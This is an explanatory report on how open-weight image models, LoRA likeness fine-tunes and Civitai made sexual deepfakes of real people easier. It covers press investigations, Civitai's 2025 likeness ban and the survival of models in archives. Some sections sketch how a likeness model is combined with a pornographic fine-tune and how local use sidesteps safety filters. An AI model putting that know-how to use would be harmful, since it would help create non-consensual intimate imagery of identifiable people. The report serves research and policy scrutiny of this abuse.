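# Open image models, fine-tunes and Civitai in sexual deepfakes of real people

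## How did open image models make sexual deepfakes easier to produce?

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The term includes real photographs leaked by an ex-partner, but this report covers sexual deepfakes, which are pictures and videos made with AI. Sexual deepfakes have become much easier to make since 2022, largely because of image models that anyone can download, small add-on files that adapt those models to one person's appearance, and websites where users exchange the files.

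*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only if it shows a real, identifiable adult, which excludes nudes of invented adults. Sexual images of children come under separate and stricter law, which in some places applies even if the child does not exist.

Before generative AI, a patient Photoshop user could fake a sexual picture of someone by putting their head on another person's body. From about 2017, AI tools for swapping faces and removing clothes spread online, but they were awkward to use. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of sexual deepfakes on an anonymous forum, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note that the face-swapping software of that period required expertise, so a small number of skilled people made the material, mainly targeting famous women. Image generators of the time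 produced unstable and often obviously fake output, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025). No tool could yet reliably turn a written description into a believable fake photograph.

### What the release of Stable Diffusion changed

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until it is good at recovering the clean pictures. The program then makes a new image, rather than a collage of stored ones, by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. The user's text steers each step towards an image that fits the description.

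Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computing. The method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) denoises a compressed version of the picture instead, which takes much less. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, builds on that method. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, it could generate images in a few seconds on consumer graphics cards.

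OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had produced roughly photorealistic images four months earlier. Stable Diffusion was different because "they released the whole thing", as the programmer Simon Willison wrote (Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

DALL-E 2 was a closed model that people could use only through OpenAI's own service, so the company could refuse a prompt, discard a finished image or suspend an account. Kamachee and colleagues list OpenAI's filters on explicit requests, celebrities' names, generated images and training data. Researchers later got some sexual content past these defences, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

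Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, run them at home and alter them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier "included by default", whose parameters "can be readily adjusted", and a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use. This filter is separate software that checks the picture after the model has made it, so people running the model on their own computers can leave it out without the developer finding out. The model itself could generate nudity because its training data, scraped from the web with little curation, included a good deal of sexual material.

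Closed models can also be used to make NCII. In late December 2025, users did this with the image-editing feature of Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak rate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI was able to step in throughout, whether or not it did so well, because it ran the service itself, whereas no developer can step in once a model is on thousands of private hard drives.

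### Fine-tuning a model on one person

On its own, the first Stable Diffusion was of limited use for making sexual deepfakes. It could generate a nude image of no one in particular, and it could depict some celebrities who appeared often in its training data, but it could not depict a classmate or a colleague.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples, filled that gap. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants better pictures of cows and trains the model on more pictures of them. In August 2022, Google researchers showed in *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) that three to five photos of a particular thing could be enough to place it in new scenes. Their thirty test subjects were objects and pets, such as backpacks, stuffed animals, sunglasses, dogs and cats. So few photos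 are enough because the base model already captures what dogs in general look like, how they sit and how light falls on fur. Fine-tuning only has to tie a new word to what distinguishes a particular dog.

The same reasoning applies to people as well as dogs. According to Kamachee and colleagues, this was when the potential victims expanded from public figures to anyone with a few photographs online.

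DreamBooth adjusts the whole network, so every new subject leaves the user with another full-size model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets rid of that burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it at Microsoft for language models, and image-makers took it up later. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, and the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

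W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds 1,048,576 parameters. If the correction has a "rank" of 8, B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Each holds 8,192 numbers, so together they hold 16,384, about 1.6% of the original. The method assumes that a narrow adaptation needs only a few independent directions of change. This worked well for language models. Hu and colleagues cut the size of one fine-tune of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

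Most of what matters about LoRA for NCII follows from that one line of algebra. With so few numbers to train, the work fits on a home computer. The finished file holds only B and A, so it is small enough to upload, post and pass around by the thousand. It does nothing without the base model, but with an open-weight base model everyone already has that half. And since the correction is simply added, a user can take it away again, replace it, or add a second one on top:

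W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The first correction might add a painter's style and the second a type of clothing. Or the first might be a likeness model, a fine-tune that reproduces one real person's appearance, and the second a fine-tune for sexual content made without any images of that person. Two corrections can interfere with each other, so the combination may not work well. The sexual content can also come from a base model that somebody has retrained on pornography. The news site Transformer found this arrangement in 2025. Most of the celebrity LoRAs covered in its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had file names or descriptions that marked them for use with separate pornographic image generators.

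Likeness models and sexual fine-tunes are hard to police as separate files. A likeness model can come with a few ordinary, fully clothed portraits and contain nothing sexual, and the sexual fine-tune need not depict anyone real. The forbidden image is made later, when someone uses the two together on their own machine. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) pointed out that a site hosting both kinds makes it easy to combine them into non-consensual pornography, even if its own rules forbid the result.

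Hawkins and colleagues examined public statements by people who make likeness models and tutorials. Some popular models drew on around 200 images of the person, but many creators reported using as few as 20, and one video tutorial advertised a training time of about 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the models. The figures are therefore other people's claims, which show how accessible the process looks from outside, but they are weak evidence of how good the results are. The card is also expensive, with an amount of memory that Cui and colleagues describe as still out of reach for many users. Even so, the process appears less demanding than the face-swapping of a few years before, and many people have more than 20 photographs on a public social media page.

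### What a model-sharing site adds

Someone who lacks the graphics card, patience or photographs to make their own file can use one that another person has made, if they can find it. Model-sharing sites help people find these files. The two most relevant here are Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation.

Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion came out. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, and had raised over $5 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which it sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Users spend Buzz to generate images on the site and to tip creators.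 They also offer it as a reward for "bounties", which are public requests for a model, a LoRA or an image that other users compete to fulfil.

Civitai is closer to a social network with a shop than to a plain file server. Creators add searchable tags and sample images to their uploads, so visitors can search for a type of person or a style and see what a file does before downloading it. Download counts and likes show which files are popular. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and votes by which users chose models to feature in the site's online generator. The generator runs on rented computers, so users don't need their own graphics card. Users who lack the skill to make a model can post a bounty, which offers a reward to someone who makes it for them.

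Wagner and Cetinic counted about 232,000 files on Civitai up to January 2025. About 4% were complete models that could produce an image on their own. About 94% were adapters, mostly LoRAs and similar add-ons, which are small files used with a complete model.

Most of those adapters had nothing to do with real people. About 15% carried the site's flag for a real person's likeness, while half of all the models had the tag "character" and a third the tag "anime". The thirty most downloaded included tools for sharpening detail, for line drawing and for imitating Chinese ink painting, as well as several that were plainly pornographic. An illustrator who wants the same invented heroine on every page of a comic needs something like a LoRA, since a text prompt will give her a slightly different face each time. A firm that wants its own product in its advertisements has the same problem, as does anyone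 who wants a portrait of their dog on the Acropolis, one of the DreamBooth examples. Even a likeness model is unobjectionable if the person depicted agreed to it. The same technique serves both these uses and abuse, so a ban on fine-tuning would take away much that people value.

### From likeness models to a single photograph

The base models kept improving. Stability AI released SDXL, a larger model than its first versions, in July 2023. In August 2024 a newer company, Black Forest Labs, released Flux, an open-weight model that produced better pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of likeness models to Civitai jumped that same month, which they attribute to Flux's quality and the low cost of customising it. But Flux sped up a practice that was already well established on Stable Diffusion. Most of the thirty most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's count were made for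 a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, though counting lifetime downloads favours older files.

Later came open-weight video models such as Alibaba's Wan, which can animate a single photograph into a clip of a few seconds. Image-editing models alter a photograph to match the user's written instruction. Some people use these image editors to strip the clothes from ordinary photographs, which researchers call nudification. Early versions of the technique existed before 2022 but were much less convincing.

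Tools that start from a photograph of the victim don't need a likeness model. The photograph already shows the victim's face, so nobody has to collect twenty pictures and train a model on them. Fine-tuning may still be needed for the sexual content, because a base model may be bad at it or its developer may have tried to filter it out, as Alibaba reports doing for Wan. But that fine-tune has to be made only once and then works on a photograph of anybody, so a would-be abuser now has almost no work to do for each new victim.

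The best evidence on which models people use comes from Cui and colleagues, who collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from one forum over 41 days in early 2026. About a third were videos, and a commercial detector attributed 66.5% of those to Wan. Among images that a model had generated as complete scenes, it attributed about 42% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. So models from 2022 and 2023 were still producing many of these images in 2026. The figures rely on the detector's best guess for each file. They exclude photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector tends to mistake those for real ones, so the share of such edits made with each model is unknown.

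In the same collection, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that gap must come from where the researchers looked. Earlier studies covered marketplaces and model-sharing sites, where uploaders cater to demand for celebrities, while users of this forum requested images of women they knew. A more informative difference is that SDXL, the usual base for ready-made celebrity LoRAs, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. This is what one would expect if people use likeness models mainly to target celebrities and need only a single photograph to target anyone else.

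## What did reporters and researchers find on Civitai before the ban?

Anyone could browse Civitai's likeness models until May 2025, when the site banned likenesses of real people. Most of what outsiders know about the period before the ban comes from a series of investigations published in 2023 by 404 Media, an independent technology news site, and from a few academic studies of Civitai's public data.

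### 404 Media's investigations

404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, published in August 2023, described thousands of pornographic models on Civitai alongside models of specific real people. Users could combine the two to make sexual images of those people, and the reporters had seen such images on Civitai, on its chat server and elsewhere online.

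Some uploaders of pornographic models wrote that they had trained them on photographs taken from Reddit or frames from professional pornography. Sex workers whose pictures were used this way told 404 Media that they had never consented and were terrified of what it would do to their lives.

That autumn Civitai introduced bounties, its paid public requests. Many of the first were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. The reporters also found at least one for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. An influencer targeted by another bounty told them that people had misused her image for years and that she didn't know what she could do about it.

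The third investigation, in December, covered Civitai's own image generator. A cloud computing company called OctoML ran it on rented Amazon servers, producing pictures from the prompts that users typed on Civitai. 404 Media's *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images* drew on leaked internal chats, which described some of the output as images that "could be categorized as child pornography". According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023), people at OctoML were alarmed by one of Civitai's most downloaded models, whose label suggested that it was fairly safe for work. The reporters also saw prompts asking for sexual images of real adults.

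Civitai and OctoML both reacted within days, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. On 5 December, the day the investigation came out, Civitai began blocking prompts that paired a celebrity's name with sexual words. It also began adding a small file to any request with a mature theme, to steer the model away from depicting children. OctoML then added its own filter to everything it generated for Civitai, which was strict enough to block a plain request for a nude woman. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML at first indicated it would keep working with Civitai, but had ended the relationship by that Saturday.

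When 404 Media tested Civitai's celebrity filter, the filter blocked requests for two famous singers but let through sexual images of other celebrities. Civitai meanwhile encouraged its users to complain to OctoML, and soon told them that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might be back the next day.

So the company that supplied the computing could cut off sexual images almost overnight, but only on the generator it ran.

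### Civitai's defence

Civitai declined to comment on the December story, but its founder, Justin Maier, spoke to the journalist Sharon Goldman in an interview that VentureBeat published after the OctoML investigation. *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* reports that Maier thought the coverage misrepresented a community made up mostly of hobbyists who made fan fiction, anime characters and fashion pictures. He told Goldman that the "bad actors" were a small portion of users and made the site an easy target. The press had reported that 60% of Civitai's content was "not safe for work" (NSFW, the usual label for sexual and other adult material). That figure came from a sample of 50,000 images from June 2023, before the site's generator had opened to the public. Civitai said that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above.

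Goldman asked why Civitai didn't ban sexual content, as some other image generators did. Maier, who grew up Mormon and disliked pornography, answered with the parable of the weeds, in which servants must let weeds and wheat grow together until the harvest because pulling up the weeds would also uproot the wheat.

Maier also made this argument on technical grounds. He said that what a model learns about one part of the body affects how it draws the others, so hobbyists who trained models for pornography had improved faces and hands for everybody. In the full VentureBeat interview, which survives as AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*, he gave Stability AI as a counterexample. After criticism of the nudity in its training data, the company retrained Stable Diffusion without most of it, and Maier thought the new model could no longer draw good-looking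 people.

This argument may well be right about anatomy, and it supports letting models learn from nudity, but it gives no reason to host a model of a particular woman who hasn't agreed to it. Civitai could have kept all its anatomical models and removed the likeness models, which is roughly what it did in 2025.

The figure of less than 20% is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Wagner and Cetinic found that the NSFW share of images on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai applied its child-safety file only to prompts with a mature theme or keyword, yet a counter showed over 1.4 million uses of the file by the evening of 5 December, while Maier put the site's output at 3 million images a day. None of this strictly contradicts the figure of less than 20%, because people don't post everything they generate and keyword matching also catches innocent prompts.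 Most sexual images on the site presumably showed invented people, so none of these figures measures NCII.

### A rule about pictures

Civitai's policy banned pictures that showed real people "in any mature or suggestive context". According to AIPressRoom, a company representative told VentureBeat that software scanned and tagged each upload, and that if it detected both a likeness model and suggestive content, a human moderator had to review the picture before it could appear.

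The policy allowed the likeness models themselves. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole because a model broke no rule as long as the preview images on its page were clean, whatever people then made with it. The representative admitted to VentureBeat that Civitai could not control a model once someone had downloaded it.

Other sites had run into the same difficulty. GitHub, where programmers share code, already banned pornographic content when copies of an app that digitally undressed women in photographs appeared there in 2019. GitHub removed some of the copies, but as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* points out, the rule did not clearly distinguish a sexual picture from a program that could make one, and several copies were still available in late 2023.

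People could ask Civitai to take down a model of themselves. Maier said that they rarely did, and that Civitai had removed the influencer's bounty after reading her comments in the press, though she had never contacted the company. The low number of requests isn't very reassuring, because people can't object to a model they don't know exists.

### How many likeness models there were

The most detailed count comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who used Civitai's public interface to collect details of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". At the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were tagged as LoRAs. The number was still rising quickly, with almost 2,400 uploads in December alone. The full number of likeness models was probably higher, since 404 Media's index of Emanuel Maiberg's articles gives a figure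 of more than 50,000.

The researchers looked up the people depicted in the hundred most downloaded models. Ninety-seven of these models showed women, one showed a man and two showed mixed groups. Nearly half depicted people who worked in film or television, a quarter depicted musicians, and 14 depicted performers in pornography. The "Celebrity" tag was also applied loosely. More than a thousand of the 34,439 models had an Instagram tag, and at least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

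The models came from a fairly small group of 2,804 accounts. About half had uploaded only one model, while a single user had uploaded 975. Tips for all the models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model, so money paid through the site doesn't seem to have been much of a motive.

Uploaders' tags can be wrong, so Hawkins and colleagues also checked a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, excluded those that hardly anyone used, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were likeness models. Of these, 96% depicted women and nine in ten were on Civitai. Among the Civitai models in this set, 44% of the new LoRAs in December 2024 for Flux, the newer base model, were likeness models.

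An earlier study, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), collected data on 87,042 models and 2.74 million images posted up to mid-December 2023, just after the OctoML affair. Civitai had flagged 13,516 of the models, or 15.5%, as depicting real people. The paper also reports that a third of the images were deepfakes, but that figure is less reliable and best ignored, because it depends on tags as vague as "realistic".

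This study links models to the pictures people posted. The 13,516 likeness models accounted for 149,227 images, or 5.5% of the total. The typical likeness model had 7 posted images, compared with 16 for other models, and the average one had well under half as many downloads. Likeness models were numerous, but most had a small audience, as one would expect of files that are each about one person.

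### What people asked others to make

Bounties show what people wanted but couldn't find or make themselves. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 323 sought a real person's likeness. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of these bounties.

Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as explicit, which is probably too low. A language model sorted the requests, and a researcher checked the ones it flagged as deepfakes. Requests for real people were counted as explicit based on Civitai's ratings of the attached sample pictures, so a request with sexual wording and an ordinary portrait could end up among the other 299. The language model also rejected explicit pictures and sorted those requests by title and description alone, so it could miss a person who appeared only in a photograph.

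Even a perfect count of explicit requests would miss many bounties intended for sexual images. Most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA rather than a picture, and requesters didn't need to say what they would use a likeness model for. According to AIPressRoom, only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries, unless they published the winning model with at least three sample images, so outsiders could not check what most requesters received.

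On some of these pages, Civitai displayed a notice that it allowed only work-safe, non-commercial images of real people, with a way for the person depicted to request removal. The notice was on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones, which left about ten without it. That is too few to support much of a claim about the difference, but the explicit requests most plainly broke Civitai's rules, and one would have hoped for the notice on all of them.

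In four cases, the requester claimed the likeness was of themselves or their spouse. One said the pictures were of his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no procedure for checking such claims, and the woman in the pictures had no way to confirm or deny his.

In August 2024, Civitai prohibited all bounties for real people, nine months before it extended the ban to the whole site. Ghosh and colleagues report that both explicit and non-explicit bounties for real people were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Some of these may be old pages that Civitai never took down, but that would also be a failure of enforcement.

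### How much of this was sexual?

The 15 million downloads are not even a rough measure of abuse, because a person may download a file and never open it, or use it to make a thousand pictures. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* also acknowledged in 2025 that a likeness model produces sexual content only if somebody chooses to use it that way.

The labels on the models mostly look innocent. Of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", which could mean no more than a swimsuit, while 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". In the set they checked by hand, about one in eight likeness models had a name that signalled sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography.

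I wouldn't put much weight on the labels, though.

Uploaders had good reason to keep previews and descriptions clean, since sexual ones could get a model removed. A few descriptions were franker. One uploader, offering a model of a pornographic actress, explained that the training pictures were explicit and that the output would tend to be explicit too. Labels were also a poor guide to how models were used. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the images Civitai had marked NSFW came from models that it had not marked NSFW.

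The posted images are better evidence. Civitai had marked 9.7% of the pictures made with models of actresses as NSFW, or about 4,900 images. The share was 15.7% for video streamers, 18.6% for performers in pornography and 3.4% for male actors. Civitai's adult ratings also cover partial nudity and graphic violence, so not all of these images were pornographic. Still, they were publicly visible on a site that prohibited even suggestive pictures of real people.

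More than 80% of the posted images in each of these groups had no such mark. Most use may have been innocent, or moderators may have removed the sexual pictures and users may have known not to post them. If users of likeness models were withholding many more of their images than other users, one might expect those models to have more downloads per posted image. The averages in Wei and colleagues work out to about 53 downloads per posted image for likeness models and 55 for the rest, so they show no sign of such withholding. This test is crude, and it would miss anyone who posted one clean portrait and kept other pictures private.

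The choice of subjects also suggests a sexual interest. Politicians appear in only 841 of the 149,227 images, which suggests that satire was not a major use. But the imbalance between women and men doesn't show how many of the pictures were sexual, because fans who wanted glamorous portraits would also choose mostly actresses and singers.

Sexual use certainly occurred, some of it in public view, but its scale is unknown because the researchers could not see what people made on their own computers. The counts are also likely to miss many of the least famous victims, since someone who trains a model on a former partner has little reason to publish it under the tag "Celebrity".

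## Why did Civitai ban likenesses of real people in 2025, and did it work?

Civitai banned likenesses of real people on 22 May 2025, the same day it lost the ability to take card payments. Payment processors, the companies that handle a site's card payments under the card networks' rules, had been pressing Civitai to change for at least a month.

### How the ban came about

Civitai announced its first set of new rules on 23 April. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the rules banned depictions of incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily excretions, guns pointed at people and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Likeness models could stay, but Civitai demonetised them and made them harder to find. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes similar restrictions in May, which Civitai introduced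 to meet an unnamed payment processor's requests.

The card processor stopped working with Civitai anyway. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that from 23 May they could no longer use a card to buy Buzz, the site's currency, or to start or renew a membership. The processor withdrew a day early, on 22 May, without warning. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within about a week, hoped to restore card payments in June, and said it had enough money to last for months.

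Users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the recent rules, since it had lost its payment processor anyway. Civitai replied that it had needed those rules just to open talks with specialist payment processors, and that reversing them would end the talks immediately.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban on likenesses of real people "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that the company had to complete it that week. The ban covered models and images of anyone, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. Fan art of Indiana Jones, for example, was banned if it showed the actor's face. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might one day allow some likeness models to return.

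### Payment firms, the law and the press

In its post, Civitai also attributed the ban to the European Union's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act. The US law, which President Trump had signed that week, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent.

The Take It Down Act can't have required the ban, at least not in May 2025. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) explains that platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report intimate images and have them removed. A company worried only about the Act could have used that year to build a reporting system. The duty also covers only intimate images, whereas Civitai was deleting portraits of clothed actors and the files that produced them.

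Payment pressure explains the timing much better, since Civitai had just lost its processor and was trying to win over another. The payment firms' objections are less clear. Civitai said that some of them considered generative-AI sites high risk, especially sites with adult material, even if the material was legal and moderated. That objection applies to AI pornography in general, so the processor that left may not have cared about likeness models in particular. If Civitai described the specialist firms' terms accurately, those firms seem to have been more tolerant of pornography but stricter about likenesses of real people. None of these firms has publicly explained its position.

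The third possible cause is press coverage. Maiberg, who had covered Civitai for 404 Media since 2023, attributes the series of policy changes to payment firms and to 404 Media's own reporting. That reporting had clearly mattered in 2023, but the likeness models stayed up for another year and a half.

Law and publicity may both have contributed to the ban by putting pressure on payment processors. While the Take It Down Act was still a bill, LA Weekly suggested that growing scrutiny could lead processors to turn away AI image generators whether or not the bill passed. This is plausible because card companies would want to avoid publicity linking them to deepfake pornography, but there is no direct evidence of the processors' reasons.

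### What happened to Civitai and its rivals

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a similar site for making images and sharing models, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. Like Civitai, it blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. By 2026 the seven large model-sharing sites with published rules all prohibited or restricted likenesses or deepfakes of real people, according to a comparison of their policies in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026).

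Also in July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because of the country's Online Safety Act. The block applied to the whole site, including anime characters and tools for sharpening detail.

Banning likenesses of real people doesn't seem to have been enough to restore card payments for the adult part of Civitai. In October 2025, Civitai turned Civitai Green, a filtered view of its site, into a separate service with its own currency. Green allowed only work-safe content and offered "traditional payment options". Sexual images stayed on the main site and required a different currency.

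According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a bigger split followed in April 2026, when Civitai moved its full catalogue, generator and adult community to a second site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni competes for Civitai's customers, so it is not an ideal source. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* mentions the second site in passing, which supports its existence but not the claim about payments.

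### Where the likeness models went

Some users had started saving files before the ban. When Civitai first said that its processor was pressuring it, several users set up a project to archive the site's models, and by late May over a hundred people had joined the project's chat server. Members of a Telegram channel for sexual deepfakes urged one another to download as many models of real people as they could. Many were too late, because Civitai made the models inaccessible sooner than they expected. One archivist told the group that they could not back up "many thousands" of models, and a prolific maker of deepfakes complained of being really affected by the removals.

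By July the archivists' group had hundreds of members and software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned likeness models there. Its reporter had a list from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded Civitai's catalogue before the ban and found that the company had since deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. The reporter therefore found roughly a tenth of the deleted models. The share that survived must be higher, since the archivists were still uploading and many people had copies on their own computers.

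Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent but, much like Civitai's old policy, did not expressly forbid likeness models. The company didn't answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer sent it links to dozens of openly pornographic models that broke even its existing rules. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of the material. Transformer soon found many more such models on the same accounts. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report it.

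Later studies show that the copies remained available. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for image models that advertised something at least one major site prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About a third of the listings (8,318) were on one archive, which indexes models from other sites and has no published content policy. Of these, 997 were for models that Civitai had removed but people could still get through the archive. Many of the files were stored on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 that the researchers traced. Four-fifths of the folders holding them had no description or an empty one, so moderators and visitors would have had little reason to report them.

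The same study found a burst of copying on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first new rules. Almost four-fifths of the archive's entries for that month appeared that day. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers put their models. But everything on the archive is a copy of something listed elsewhere, so the burst looks more like a few archivists running a script than thousands of developers deciding to move.

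They also report that the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This does not show that the likeness ban failed, because the ban came late in May and the count consists mostly of ordinary pornography and copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models were likenesses or deepfakes of real people.

Cui and colleagues give a much higher figure for removed models that remain available. In threads they collected from 4chan, an anonymous forum, in early 2026, they found links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, including 864 LoRAs of particular people. Of the explicit models, 98.7% were shared through one archive, and 63% of the models shared through that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once.

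Cui and colleagues' 63% and Wang and colleagues' 12% (997 of 8,318) are compatible because they describe different sets of models. Wang and colleagues counted every harmful model their searches found on the archive, whereas Cui and colleagues counted the explicit ones that forum users chose to share. People have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, so deleted models are probably common among the links. Neither figure measures how likely a deleted model is to survive. Estimating that requires starting with a list of deleted models and looking for each file, as 404 Media did.

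### Still obtainable, but harder to find

Before the ban, anyone could find a likeness model on Civitai by searching for the celebrity's name. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", so searching there for the celebrity would not find them. The archivists built an outside index that lets people find the copies, but most of Civitai's visitors had presumably never heard of it.

Forum posts suggest that the difference mattered to some users. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in long-running 4chan threads about making NCII. One user complained in July that since Civitai's ban people had to make new celebrity LoRAs privately, and reported finding none for two particular women. The guides that regulars posted in each new thread led to only 156 LoRAs, of 141 women, and many of the guides had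 disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

Asking a stranger for a finished picture rarely worked either. The researchers counted 17,702 requests for images but matched only 62 to a reply that fulfilled them. Their method probably missed some fulfilled requests, because it relied on direct replies and an imperfect classifier, but these threads were clearly a poor substitute for a searchable catalogue.

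They were a better place to learn. Of 71 named users who began posting images after taking part in some other way, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught or shared resources. One commenter claimed to have made a LoRA of every girl they knew. Civitai's ban doesn't affect private models like these or newer tools that need only one photograph.

### Did the ban move abuse elsewhere?

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that this may be because people who had used Civitai turned to the forum.

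That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with. A July peak is also rather late for a reaction to a ban in May. Several other things could have caused it. In July, Tensor.Art restricted celebrity models and British users lost access to Civitai. Stability AI changed its terms from 31 July to prohibit sexually explicit images, which led Civitai to withdraw that company's core models from its own generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). 404 Media and Transformer also published articles about Hugging Face in July, which may have alerted some readers to the archive.

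*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) has a stronger design and covers the same spring and summer. It examines three websites between November 2024 and September 2025 to see what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed about a week later.

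To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a method called synthetic control. Each website had a section where people posted or requested deepfakes and many sections for other pornography. The researchers built a weighted average of the other sections that closely followed the deepfake section before the two events. The estimated effect in week t is the gap between the real section and this artificial one:

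gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … + wₙXₙ(t)]

Here Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each X is the number of posts in another section, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. If deepfake posts had only followed the website's overall activity, the gap would have stayed near zero.

It grew instead. On one website, which the researchers do not name, the deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than its artificial twin. On a second, the section for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts a week, while the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's adult requests section gained about 3,294 a week. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections as if each had been the one affected. On the first website, the deepfake section stood out more than any of the 26 others, which would happen by chance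 about one time in 27. The 4chan comparison included only ten sections, so even the most extreme result would happen by chance one time in ten.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that legal pressure and the closure of MrDeepfakes mainly moved activity elsewhere. Their evidence of growth is fairly convincing, but their explanation for it is less so. On the first website, deepfake posts began to outpace those in the comparison sections in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for much of late April. A more basic problem with the comparison is that if the tools for making deepfakes improved during 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than sections for vintage or amateur pornography even if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

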